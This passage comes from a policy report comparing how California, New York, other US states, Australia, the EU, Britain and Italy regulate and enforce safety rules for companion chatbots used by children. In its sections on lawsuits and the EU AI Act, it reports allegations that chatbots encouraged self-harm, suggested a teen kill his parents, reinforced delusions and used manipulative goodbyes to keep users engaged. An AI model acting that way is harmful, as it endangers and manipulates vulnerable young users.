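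Large operators already have the users and records needed to test their safeguards. OpenAI's first report on teenage use gave average daily minutes and responses to break reminders, which don't show how the teenagers fared. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data so that outside researchers can see what children ask, when they show distress and how their reliance changes. Researchers would still have to link those records, with consent, to what happened to the children at home and at school.

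## Auditing and enforcing the standards in the United States

From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to test for harm to children before releasing a product and to document the results. By 2029, the largest operators must also have an outside auditor check their compliance. These duties come from SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*. The release states as fact that Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT", an allegation OpenAI disputes.

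### From advice to law

New York passed the first American law written specifically for chatbots in 2025, as part of its state budget. It required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, but had no separate rules for minors. California's governor signed SB 243 that October. It required operators to remind users they knew were minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot was not human. Operators also had to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

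The governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual interaction. He objected that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Early in 2026 the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbot safety. Other child-safety groups criticised the proposal, and the two halted it. In its July analysis of SB 1119, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes the bill as building on that measure. OpenAI therefore helped draft the framework on which California based its law.

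Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users, and ten add duties towards minors. The Virginia legislature's count of 16 is higher because it includes every kind of chatbot law passed in 2026, such as those on mental health products.

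New York's second law, S. 9051-B, followed in October. The Associated Press report on ABC News describes a dozen prohibited features and a start date that match print B of the bill. New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing on changes that the legislature passes later, so amendments may come in early 2027.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | New York's first companion law |
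| January 2026 | Main duties of California's SB 243 |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's second law; California's duty to determine users' ages |
| During 2027 | Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington |
| 1 July 2027 | Most of SB 1119; annual reports to California's suicide prevention office under SB 243 |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits in California |
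| 1 January 2032 | End of California's audit exemption for smaller operators |

### Which products the laws cover

| Law | Products covered | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Chatbots that respond like a person, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship | Customer service, internal business tools, video game characters, stand-alone voice devices |
| New York, S. 9051-B | Any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language | Internal business tools; customer service and research tools that cannot respond on other topics |
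| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Chatbots that simulate human conversation | Business tools and other narrow uses |
| Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship | Business tools and other narrow uses, except in Hawaii |

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so the definition may include products that nobody markets as companions. The Assembly committee thinks ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. TechNet, a trade association that opposed parts of SB 1119, also reads the definition as including general-purpose systems. Some legal analysts are less sure because the long list of exemptions could leave mainstream chatbots outside the definition, according to the Virginia legislature's report, *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026).

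SB 1119 also exempts colleges and universities that provide a chatbot only for education, but it does not exempt schools. The homework company with 20,000 students would therefore have to argue that its product is not a companion. It could claim that the chatbot can't sustain a relationship because it has no characters and no memory between conversations. A prosecutor could reply that students confide in it every week. That argument is irrelevant in New York because the state's definition is wider.

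#### Lobbying over exemptions

Industry representatives helped narrow the laws. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support from SB 243 after companies obtained changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. TechNet has told legislators that early versions of the bill required independent audits, and that this requirement was dropped after industry objected to the cost and the risk to trade secrets.

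In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the law Oregon had just passed. The bills closely resembled Oregon's law but limited victims' ability to sue, and some left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. Five also exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could have excluded Google and Meta products such as a chatbot inside a social media app.

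Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote the exemptions. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had seen no model bill.

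All of the six states except Arizona had companion laws by September. Hawaii's final law has none of the exemptions for business or other narrow uses found in the other eleven laws, according to Tobey and colleagues, so lobbying did not succeed everywhere.

Companies and their critics also disagreed about when an operator should count as knowing that a user is a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Safety advocates saw a loophole in this kind of wording, because an operator could ignore strong signs that a user was a minor as long as the user had not said so. The Chamber of Progress warned that the same wording could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behaviour. SB 1119 and New York's second law largely close the loophole by requiring operators to deal with users' ages.

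### California's system of checks

#### Before release

The text of SB 1119 that GovBuddy published requires an operator to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise its test results for each, describe its methods and name any child-safety experts it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

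The law sets no minimum score, so an operator could record that its chatbot mishandles one crisis in ten, add a measure it considers reasonable, and release the product. The record would still show that the operator knew about the problem.

The operator also decides, at least initially, whether an update is a "substantial modification", which the law defines as a change that materially affects how the chatbot works or performs. A new underlying model would probably qualify, and so might a few new lines in the chatbot's standing instructions if they made it much more affectionate. A chatbot already on sale in July 2027 may need no assessment until its next major update, although the rules on its behaviour will apply at once.

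#### After release

Operators that admit children must publish a child safety policy describing, in general terms, how they meet the law's main requirements, but they don't have to publish the risk assessment. They must also let outsiders report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by 2028. A school counsellor who sees a chatbot tell a 13-year-old to skip meals could use both channels. The law doesn't require the operator to publish incident reports or pass them to the state.

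The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later. The operator must arrange another every two years and before releasing a major update that its own assessment rates as riskier for children. The auditor checks whether the operator has the required policies and follows them, and describes the testing behind each safeguard. The operator then has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary and 90 days to publish a shorter one.

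These audits are closer to financial audits than to the product tests that Common Sense Media runs. An auditor must report what testing the operator documented but does not have to open a teenage account and try the chatbot. An operator with thorough paperwork and weak tests could receive a good report. A careful auditor would repeat some of the tests anyway, and legislators could require all auditors to do so.

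A companion law, AB 1405, governs the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it or hold interests that would impair their independence. CIO Dive reported that the governor signed SB 813 at the same time, which covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

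The timing leaves a loophole for the first audits. SB 1119's detailed rules on auditors' independence apply only if AB 1405 fails to become law. AB 1405's rules bind registered auditors, and nobody has to register before January 2029. An operator that completes its first audit in 2028 could apparently hire an unregistered auditor who meets only SB 1119's general requirement to be an "independent third party". The state could avoid this by opening the register early.

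#### Who escapes the audits

Until 2032, the audit requirement doesn't apply to an operator with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year. An app that charges $10 a month would need nearly 4.2 million paying subscribers to reach that threshold. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI exceed it, but many apps built for companionship probably fall below it.

Revenue is a poor measure of how many children a product can affect. Character.AI had about two million users under 18 when it announced its ban, yet it struggled to earn money. The revenue exemption addresses a real complaint, because a fixed audit cost is a greater burden for a company with ten employees than for Google. A threshold based on the number of minors using the product would match the risk better, and the state could let small operators share an auditor or have a cheaper audit. Exempt companies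 must still follow the other rules and can face penalties.

The exemption was one of several changes between the draft that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 and the final law.

| Subject | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Smaller operators | No exemption in the committee's summary | Exempt until 2032 below $500 million in revenue |
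| Full audit report | Sent to the attorney general | Available to the attorney general for cause |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | No provision |
| Incident reports | Outsiders could read one another's | Outsiders can submit them |
| Punitive damages | Listed for prosecutors and families | Not listed |

Most of these changes favour operators. Start-ups had complained about the cost of audits, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the penalties excessive. The privacy group Oakland Privacy had also recommended one of the changes, audits every two years. Researchers' loss of access to audit data is the change that matters most for learning which safeguards work, because the data could have helped outsiders compare operators.

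#### A six-month gap in 2027

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, but most of their replacements do not take effect until July 2027. The law sets no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. From then until 30 June, California's chatbot laws will apparently require no break reminders for minors and no measures against sexual images. Operators will have to determine users' ages from January, but until July almost none of their duties under these laws will depend on a user's age.

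The gap looks like a drafting mistake. TechNet had complained that the two laws set different standards for the same subject, and the committee suggested aligning them. Legislators seem to have removed the overlap without matching the dates.

The gap in the rules until July may make little practical difference. SB 243 will still require a crisis protocol and a notice for users who might think they are talking to a person, and New York's stricter rules start in January. An operator would gain little by removing a sexual-content filter that it must restore six months later. The legislature could still close the gap with an urgent bill that keeps the old rules in force until July.

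### Penalties and the right to sue

| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | New York, S. 9051-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors; a harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | The attorney general |
| Penalties to the state | None listed | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |
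| Money for victims | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages | Damages and restitution that the attorney general obtains |
| Court orders | Yes | Yes, at the request of the attorney general or a family | Yes, including destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |

SB 1119 gives families a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for a prosecutor, but only over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and prohibited replies. A missing audit, a failure to determine a child's age and the sale of a child's data are not grounds for a family to sue under it. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. If a boy spent $800 on virtual gifts because a character said it would leave him otherwise, he would have no claim for the money under this law, although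 a prosecutor could act.

SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 still applies to violations of its remaining rules, such as the crisis protocol. It will no longer apply to sexual images shown to a known minor, because SB 1119 deletes the rule on such images. A family that can prove this kind of violation but not serious harm will therefore be worse off.

New York's law gives families no new right to sue, but the state's attorney general can go to court before a violation happens, seek the operator's profits, and ask a court to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability. An order to destroy a model could cost a company far more than a fine. It is unclear when data counts as "unlawfully obtained", but the term might include everything a 14-year-old confided to a chatbot after it illegally told her that it loved her.

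#### Ten thousand affected children

Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot tell children "I missed you", a claim of emotion that California and New York both prohibit. Over a month, the chatbot sends the message 30 times to each of 10,000 children in each state. The table shows the maximum penalties under three ways of counting violations.

| What counts as one violation | California, negligent | California, intentional | New York |
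|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty update | $50 million | $150 million | $25,000 |
| Each child | $50 million | $150 million | $250 million |
| Each message | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

New York's maximum penalty for the same conduct could be $25,000 or $7.5 billion. California's lowest possible maximum is higher because its law multiplies each violation by the number of affected children, so a single fault can cost up to $50 million.

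The laws' wording gives some guidance on how to count violations. New York makes it unlawful to provide unsafe features to "a covered user", which suggests at least one violation for each child. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent prohibited replies, so the violation is probably the operator's failure to take them, not each message. But the Chamber of Commerce coalition warned that each missed periodic reminder could count separately, which would quickly produce penalties in the billions.

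A legislature can specify in advance how violations are counted. One of the two bills that Virginia studied in 2026 set a maximum of $50,000 per violation and counted each day of non-compliance separately. Under that rule, a month-long fault would cost up to $1.5 million, whether it reached ten children or 10,000. The penalty is predictable but gives a large operator little reason to worry. California's rule better reflects the number of children, and its courts could keep penalties proportionate because the amounts are maximums.

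A large penalty also deters only companies that can pay it. If an operator goes bankrupt, a state or family with a claim against it must compete with its other creditors. Regulators would protect children better by finding a fault in its first week than by winning a $50 million penalty that the company cannot pay.

#### Whether prosecutors have the resources

Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, told Transformer that attorneys general often lack staff and have to ask for money. JCOTS adds that states have no technical agency to clarify vague rules or supervise audits. Both are arguments for letting families sue. Businesses reply that allowing private suits encourages frivolous claims, and TechNet objected that an operator in California could face three overlapping legal actions over one conversation.

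California's thresholds for harm partly address that objection. Under the law, penalties go to the office of the prosecutor who brings the case, or into an enforcement fund if the attorney general brings it. The families receive none of the money. This arrangement could help with the shortage of staff, but it also gives prosecutors a financial reason to pursue rich companies.

Attorneys general can also clarify vague laws by issuing rules. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for the state law that takes effect in 2027.

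### Lawsuits by families and states

Families began suing before these laws existed, using older rules on dangerous products and dishonest business practices. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes four legal theories. A family can argue that the chatbot's design was unreasonably dangerous, that the company failed to warn about known risks, that it carelessly released the product without adequate testing, or that it marketed the product deceptively. Families can still make these arguments because SB 1119 adds to existing duties without replacing them.

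Causation is often the hardest point to prove. In a claim over a defective design, a family has to show that the defect contributed to the harm, which is difficult when a teenager was already distressed. A state that sues over deceptive marketing can focus on what the company told the public about safety. That may be easier to prove, but any penalties go mainly to the state.

The best-known private case is Megan Garcia's suit over the death of Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's free speech defence and let the suit go ahead on a product liability theory. The case later settled, so there is no appeals court ruling for other courts to follow.

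Other private lawsuits allege that chatbots harmed their users. In 2024 a Texas family sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots encouraged their autistic son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a justified response to limits on his screen time. OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a father sued Google in March 2026 over his son's suicide, and suggests that rulings in such cases could set safety standards before legislators do.

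States have also sued. Kentucky accused Character.AI in January 2026 of using deceptive and addictive design to keep minors using its product. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company in May over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on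 children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry.

Five of the eight states suing OpenAI have no companion chatbot law, and the laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had not yet taken effect. The states are therefore suing under general consumer protection law, which doesn't require a new statute. Suits of this kind had already won $942 million from Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. All but one member of the coalition against OpenAI are Republicans, and the coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

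In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies describing parents' reports of chatbots that posed as adults and pursued children romantically. They asked for 16 safeguards, including independent audits, recalls of products that companies can't make safe, and executive pay tied partly to safety. The letter has no legal force, but a prosecutor could cite it as evidence that a company knew about a risk.

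### The federal government

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots' safety, limited minors' use and informed parents about risks. More than a year later, the commission appears to have published no findings and brought no case as a result. It also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), but those subpoenas seem to belong to a separate investigation.

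Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed the main bills.

| Bill | Main provisions | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans minors from AI companions and requires age verification | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Bans advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Requires disclosures, crisis referrals and break reminders for minors; blocks state laws on the same matters | Introduced |
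| KIDS Act | Requires disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders, as part of a wider law on online services | Passed by the House |

Descriptions of the CHATBOT Act vary. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that the version led by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would require "family accounts" that let parents control children's use. At the end of October, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

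The SAFE BOTs Act would also order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, similar to the long-term research that the APA panel wanted. The act's break reminder after three hours is much weaker than California's default limit of two hours a day. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal law that would include evidence-based interaction guidelines, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a pause and referral when a user asks about self-harm.

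#### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws. It made an exception for child safety, which led several states to focus on minors, according to JCOTS. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a general override would have to come from Congress, as the SAFE BOTs Act proposes.

Companies argue that one national standard would be simpler than many, and they have some cause for complaint because the twelve laws differ. Colorado requires commercially reasonable methods of estimating users' ages, while Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of access to sexual content. Washington bars chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, whereas several other states limit the ban to minors. Connecticut forbids operators from offering minors a companion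 chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot can produce certain harmful interactions.

California requires operators to test for harm and record what they find, which could expose them to liability under Connecticut's standard. Nearly every chatbot fails some of the time, so an honest test makes failure foreseeable, and a lawyer in Connecticut could use the results as evidence. The Chamber of Commerce coalition raised a related concern, that disclosing risk assessments could discourage candour and invite lawsuits. A legislature could reduce the problem by giving operators some legal protection for faults they find and promptly fix.

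The twelve laws differ less than their number suggests. Several follow California's SB 243, and an operator can meet most of their shared requirements with one disclosure and one good crisis protocol. The requirements that differ cost more to meet, because the operator must either apply the strictest rule everywhere or change the chatbot by location, and that cost would burden small companies most.

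State laws also let legislators see how different rules work. If companies don't change their products nationwide, researchers could compare teenagers in states with strict rules to those in states without them. The case for a national standard depends on what it requires. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would end that comparison, while a strong one would protect children in the 38 states that had no companion law by September 2026.

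#### Free speech

The First Amendment is probably the greatest legal threat to these laws. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety, as Axios notes, and operators could argue that the new rules regulate what a chatbot may say.

The Assembly committee's staff answer that free speech belongs to people. A company that publishes an article passes on a message that somebody chose, but no programmer chooses the wording of a language model's reply to a teenager, so restricting that reply may not restrict any person's expression. The staff cite a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology can weaken the link between an AI's output and a person's protected speech.

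That argument has two problems. Barrett's opinion was a concurrence, which does not bind other courts, and it concerned how social media companies select posts. Users also have rights, including a right to receive information, and the law professor Cass Sunstein, whom the staff quote in support, accepts that restrictions on AI speech could violate the rights of human beings.

The more carefully a company shapes its chatbot's personality, the stronger its claim that the replies express the company's own choices. But making that claim will make it harder for the company to deny responsibility when the chatbot encourages a child to hurt herself.

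Some rules should be easier to defend than others. A ban on telling a child that the chatbot is human resembles ordinary laws against deceiving customers. Limits on memory and notifications regulate how the product works rather than the opinions it expresses, and JCOTS recommends that legislators target such design features instead of content. New York's ban on "personal opinions" looks hardest to defend, because it prohibits harmless remarks such as a view on a student's essay. Both states' laws allow a court to strike down one provision and keep the rest, so New York could lose that rule and still enforce its ban on sexual content.

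## How other countries enforce comparable standards

Regulators outside the United States aren't bound by the First Amendment, and most began with laws written before companion chatbots became popular. Some countries make industry codes binding on chatbot companies. Others apply general laws on online safety or AI, or data-protection laws, which control how companies may handle users' personal information.

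| Rules | Who acts | What triggers action | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, industry codes | eSafety Commissioner | A company disobeys a direction to comply with a code | A$49.5 million |
| Australia, duty of care (from late 2027) | eSafety Commissioner; users can also sue | A service fails to reduce foreseeable harm | 5% of global revenue |
| EU, AI Act | National authorities | An AI system exploits a person's age in a way likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of global turnover |
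| EU, Digital Services Act | European Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for others | A platform open to minors lacks a high level of privacy, safety and security | 6% of global turnover |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | Ofcom | A covered service fails in its duties on illegal or harmful content | £18 million or 10% of global revenue |
| Britain, data protection and Children's Code | Data-protection regulator | A service misuses children's data | £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover |
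| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National regulators, such as Italy's Garante | A company processes data unlawfully | €20 million or 4% of global turnover |

Where the EU and British laws give two figures, the higher one is the limit.

### Australia

#### Codes that industry writes

In Australia, industry groups draft the codes on age-restricted material. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers a code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards", according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). The Commissioner can then enforce the code.

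Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, objected that an earlier draft of the industry codes did not cover companion chatbot features in social media and some other communication services. The industry submitted a final draft in July 2025, and eSafety registered six codes that September. The codes took effect in March 2026.

A companion chatbot must now either avoid generating sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or use suitable age assurance to keep children away from it. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. The codes do not stop a chatbot from telling a 13-year-old that it loves her, as long as the conversation contains no restricted material.

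#### What four companion services told the regulator

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers their practices from July to September 2025. None of the four had robust age checks, relying instead on app store ratings or the age users gave at sign-up. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to support, and Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

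These answers describe the period before the six codes took effect, so they do not prove that any company breached the codes. The answers are also self-reported. A company has little reason to say falsely that it has no safety team, but its claim that a safeguard works needs testing.

The user complaint figures are harder to interpret. Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm material in the three months, Chai 28 and Nomi two. Character.AI was the most popular of the four among Australian children, so it would receive more reports even if it were no more dangerous. Chub AI's terms did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so users had no clear rule to cite in a complaint.

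After receiving the notices, Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety reported that Character.AI introduced age assurance there in early 2026 and removed chat for minors, Nomi promised better age checks, and Chai put its companions behind a subscription. A subscription will deter some children, but it doesn't establish a user's age. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States and ended open-ended chat for minors everywhere, so the Australian notice wasn't the only reason for its changes.

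eSafety estimates that about 200,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 have used an AI companion. That is 8% of the age group, based on a survey of 1,950 children, whereas 79% had used a companion or a general assistant. A regulator that supervised only dedicated companion apps would miss most young users.

The regulator does not appear to have announced a penalty against a companion chatbot under the new codes. In a statement quoted by iDrop News' *Australia Is Taking Its Teen Social Media Ban to the Next Level*, it warned that it could also act against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". Acting against them could help when a small foreign company ignores the regulator, because Apple and Google have much more to lose in Australia.

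#### The duty of care

On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which will replace the codes. The Act requires online services to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt, and its main duties start in a year (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). Some parts have already started, including powers to block apps that make fake nude images (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*).

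A late amendment to the Australian bill applies only to chatbots that both simulate emotional intimacy and encourage or foster a child's dependence on them "in place of human relationships", according to the wording in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). This is narrower than the ban on emotional intimacy that news reports describe, and children may still use chatbots.

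A chatbot might tell a 14-year-old "I missed you" and then ask whether she has made up with her best friend. California and New York prohibit the first statement because it claims an emotion. Under the Australian wording, the operator could argue that the chatbot was encouraging a human relationship. The case against the operator would be strong if the chatbot told her every night that it understood her better than her friends did. The Australian test is closer to the harm that worries psychologists, but a regulator would usually need many conversations to prove a violation, while one reply might be enough in New York.

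The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, obtained a right for individuals and groups to sue services that breach the duty. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said in a media release that the original framework had no dedicated route to compensation for people already harmed (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). A separate complaints body will offer a quicker alternative to court.

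The Greens also secured the higher maximum fine. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*, says 5% of global revenue replaced the A$109 million the government first proposed, while Stan reports the two figures as alternatives. If 5% is the only limit, a small companion app with A$40 million in revenue could be fined at most A$2 million, far below the present maximum of A$49.5 million. If the A$109 million maximum also applies, the app could still face a fine large enough to close it.

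Critics object to the law's breadth. The US ambassador said that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push companies to censor lawful speech, and the leader of the opposition has promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election. The meaning of "emotional intimacy" is open to argument, as is the meaning of similar terms in New York. The requirement of dependence narrows the term, but operators will need guidance on how the regulator will recognise dependence in a chat log.

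### The European Union

#### The AI Act's ban on exploiting age

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. To prove a breach, an authority must show that the system exploits such a vulnerability, that it aims to materially distort the person's behaviour or has that effect, and that this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

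The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to distort a child's behavior, and the authority can act before a child is hurt. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges. A companion chatbot that persuades a lonely 13-year-old to stop eating could also fall under the ban.

Ordinary flattery probably would not cause the significant harm this ban requires. The manipulative goodbyes in De Freitas's experiments kept adults chatting for less than two extra minutes, which is hard to call significant. An authority would have to show that the effects of such replies accumulate into significant harm to a child over several months, and researchers have little such evidence about minors. No authority appears to have fined a chatbot company under this ban.

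A separate part of the AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines unless this is obvious. This rule applies to every user, so the operator doesn't need to know anyone's age.

#### The Digital Services Act

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to provide them with a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published compliance guidelines that recommend making accounts private by default and turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as streaks and push notifications. Chatbots built into a platform should not switch on automatically, and the platform should not nudge minors into using them. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge compliance.

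An "online platform" in this law is a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public. Instagram is one, so Article 28 applies to the Meta AI chatbot inside it. A homework chatbot that answers each student privately doesn't meet the definition. Character.AI partly fits because it publishes characters that users create, but a private conversation with one doesn't spread anything to the public. Article 28 also exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, which could leave out many companion apps.

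A chatbot's search function can separately count as a search engine. The largest search engines must assess and reduce risks to minors but are not subject to Article 28. The EU's most detailed advice on protecting minors therefore does not directly cover private conversations with ChatGPT, where teenagers are most likely to confide.

#### Proposals on age and addictive design

In November 2025, the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92 for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's permission. The resolution has no legal force, because only the Commission can propose such a law. The Parliament also asked for measures against addictive design to be included in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission had planned to propose in late 2026.

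Enforcing a minimum age requires a way to check users' ages. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026), the European Commission has set out a common approach to age-verification technology for the whole EU. If every member state accepts the same proof of age, a companion app would not need a different check in each country.

### Britain

#### The Children's Code

Britain's Children's Code has applied since September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. It sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the service is meant for adults. Privacy settings must be high by default, and location tracking and profiling must be off by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason to do otherwise, taking the child's best interests into account. A service must not use design tricks to persuade children to weaken their privacy settings.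 If it lets parents monitor a child, it must give the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored.

ChatGPT's help page lists training on linked teenagers' chats as on by default. Under the Children's Code, OpenAI would need to show a compelling reason for that default. Improving the model for everyone might be a good reason for the company, but it would be harder to show that this benefits the individual teenager whose chats are used. Persistent memory raises the same question, because a lasting record of a teenager's moods looks much like a profile. The code protects children until they turn 18, while COPPA, the American children's privacy law, stops at 13.

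The code explains what British data-protection law expects. Breaching the code is not in itself illegal, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which then enforced the law, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to users, including those aged 13 to 17, before launching it. The regulator warned that it might order Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

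The regulator could act over the missing assessment without first showing that a child had been harmed. But a better assessment of data risks doesn't show that the chatbot gives teenagers better answers.

#### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates services through which users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has confirmed that the Act covers a chatbot only if it provides one of these services. Many stand-alone chatbots therefore fall outside the Act, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026).

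Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that when a user posts a chatbot's message on social media, the UK's Online Safety Act treats it like a message that a person wrote. But the Act may not apply if the chatbot sends the same words privately to a 13-year-old. Adding web search could bring the product under the Act, even if the search function has nothing to do with the danger.

Parliament began to close the gap on 29 April 2026, when the Crime and Policing Act became law. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) describes chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. The change depends on ministers, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* expected them to use their new powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which does not require a new Act. The government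 was also consulting on children's online safety until 26 May.

Rules on illegal content would help in the most dangerous conversations, such as those in which a chatbot encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain. They would not stop a chatbot from simulating a romance with a 15-year-old in language that isn't sexually explicit, or from begging her to stay in the conversation. To prevent this, Britain would need rules on content that is legal but harmful to children, or rules on the design of companion chatbots.

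### Italy's case against Replika

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the order suspended the service in Italy. Replika's terms excluded minors, but at the time the app had no way of checking users' ages, at registration or later.

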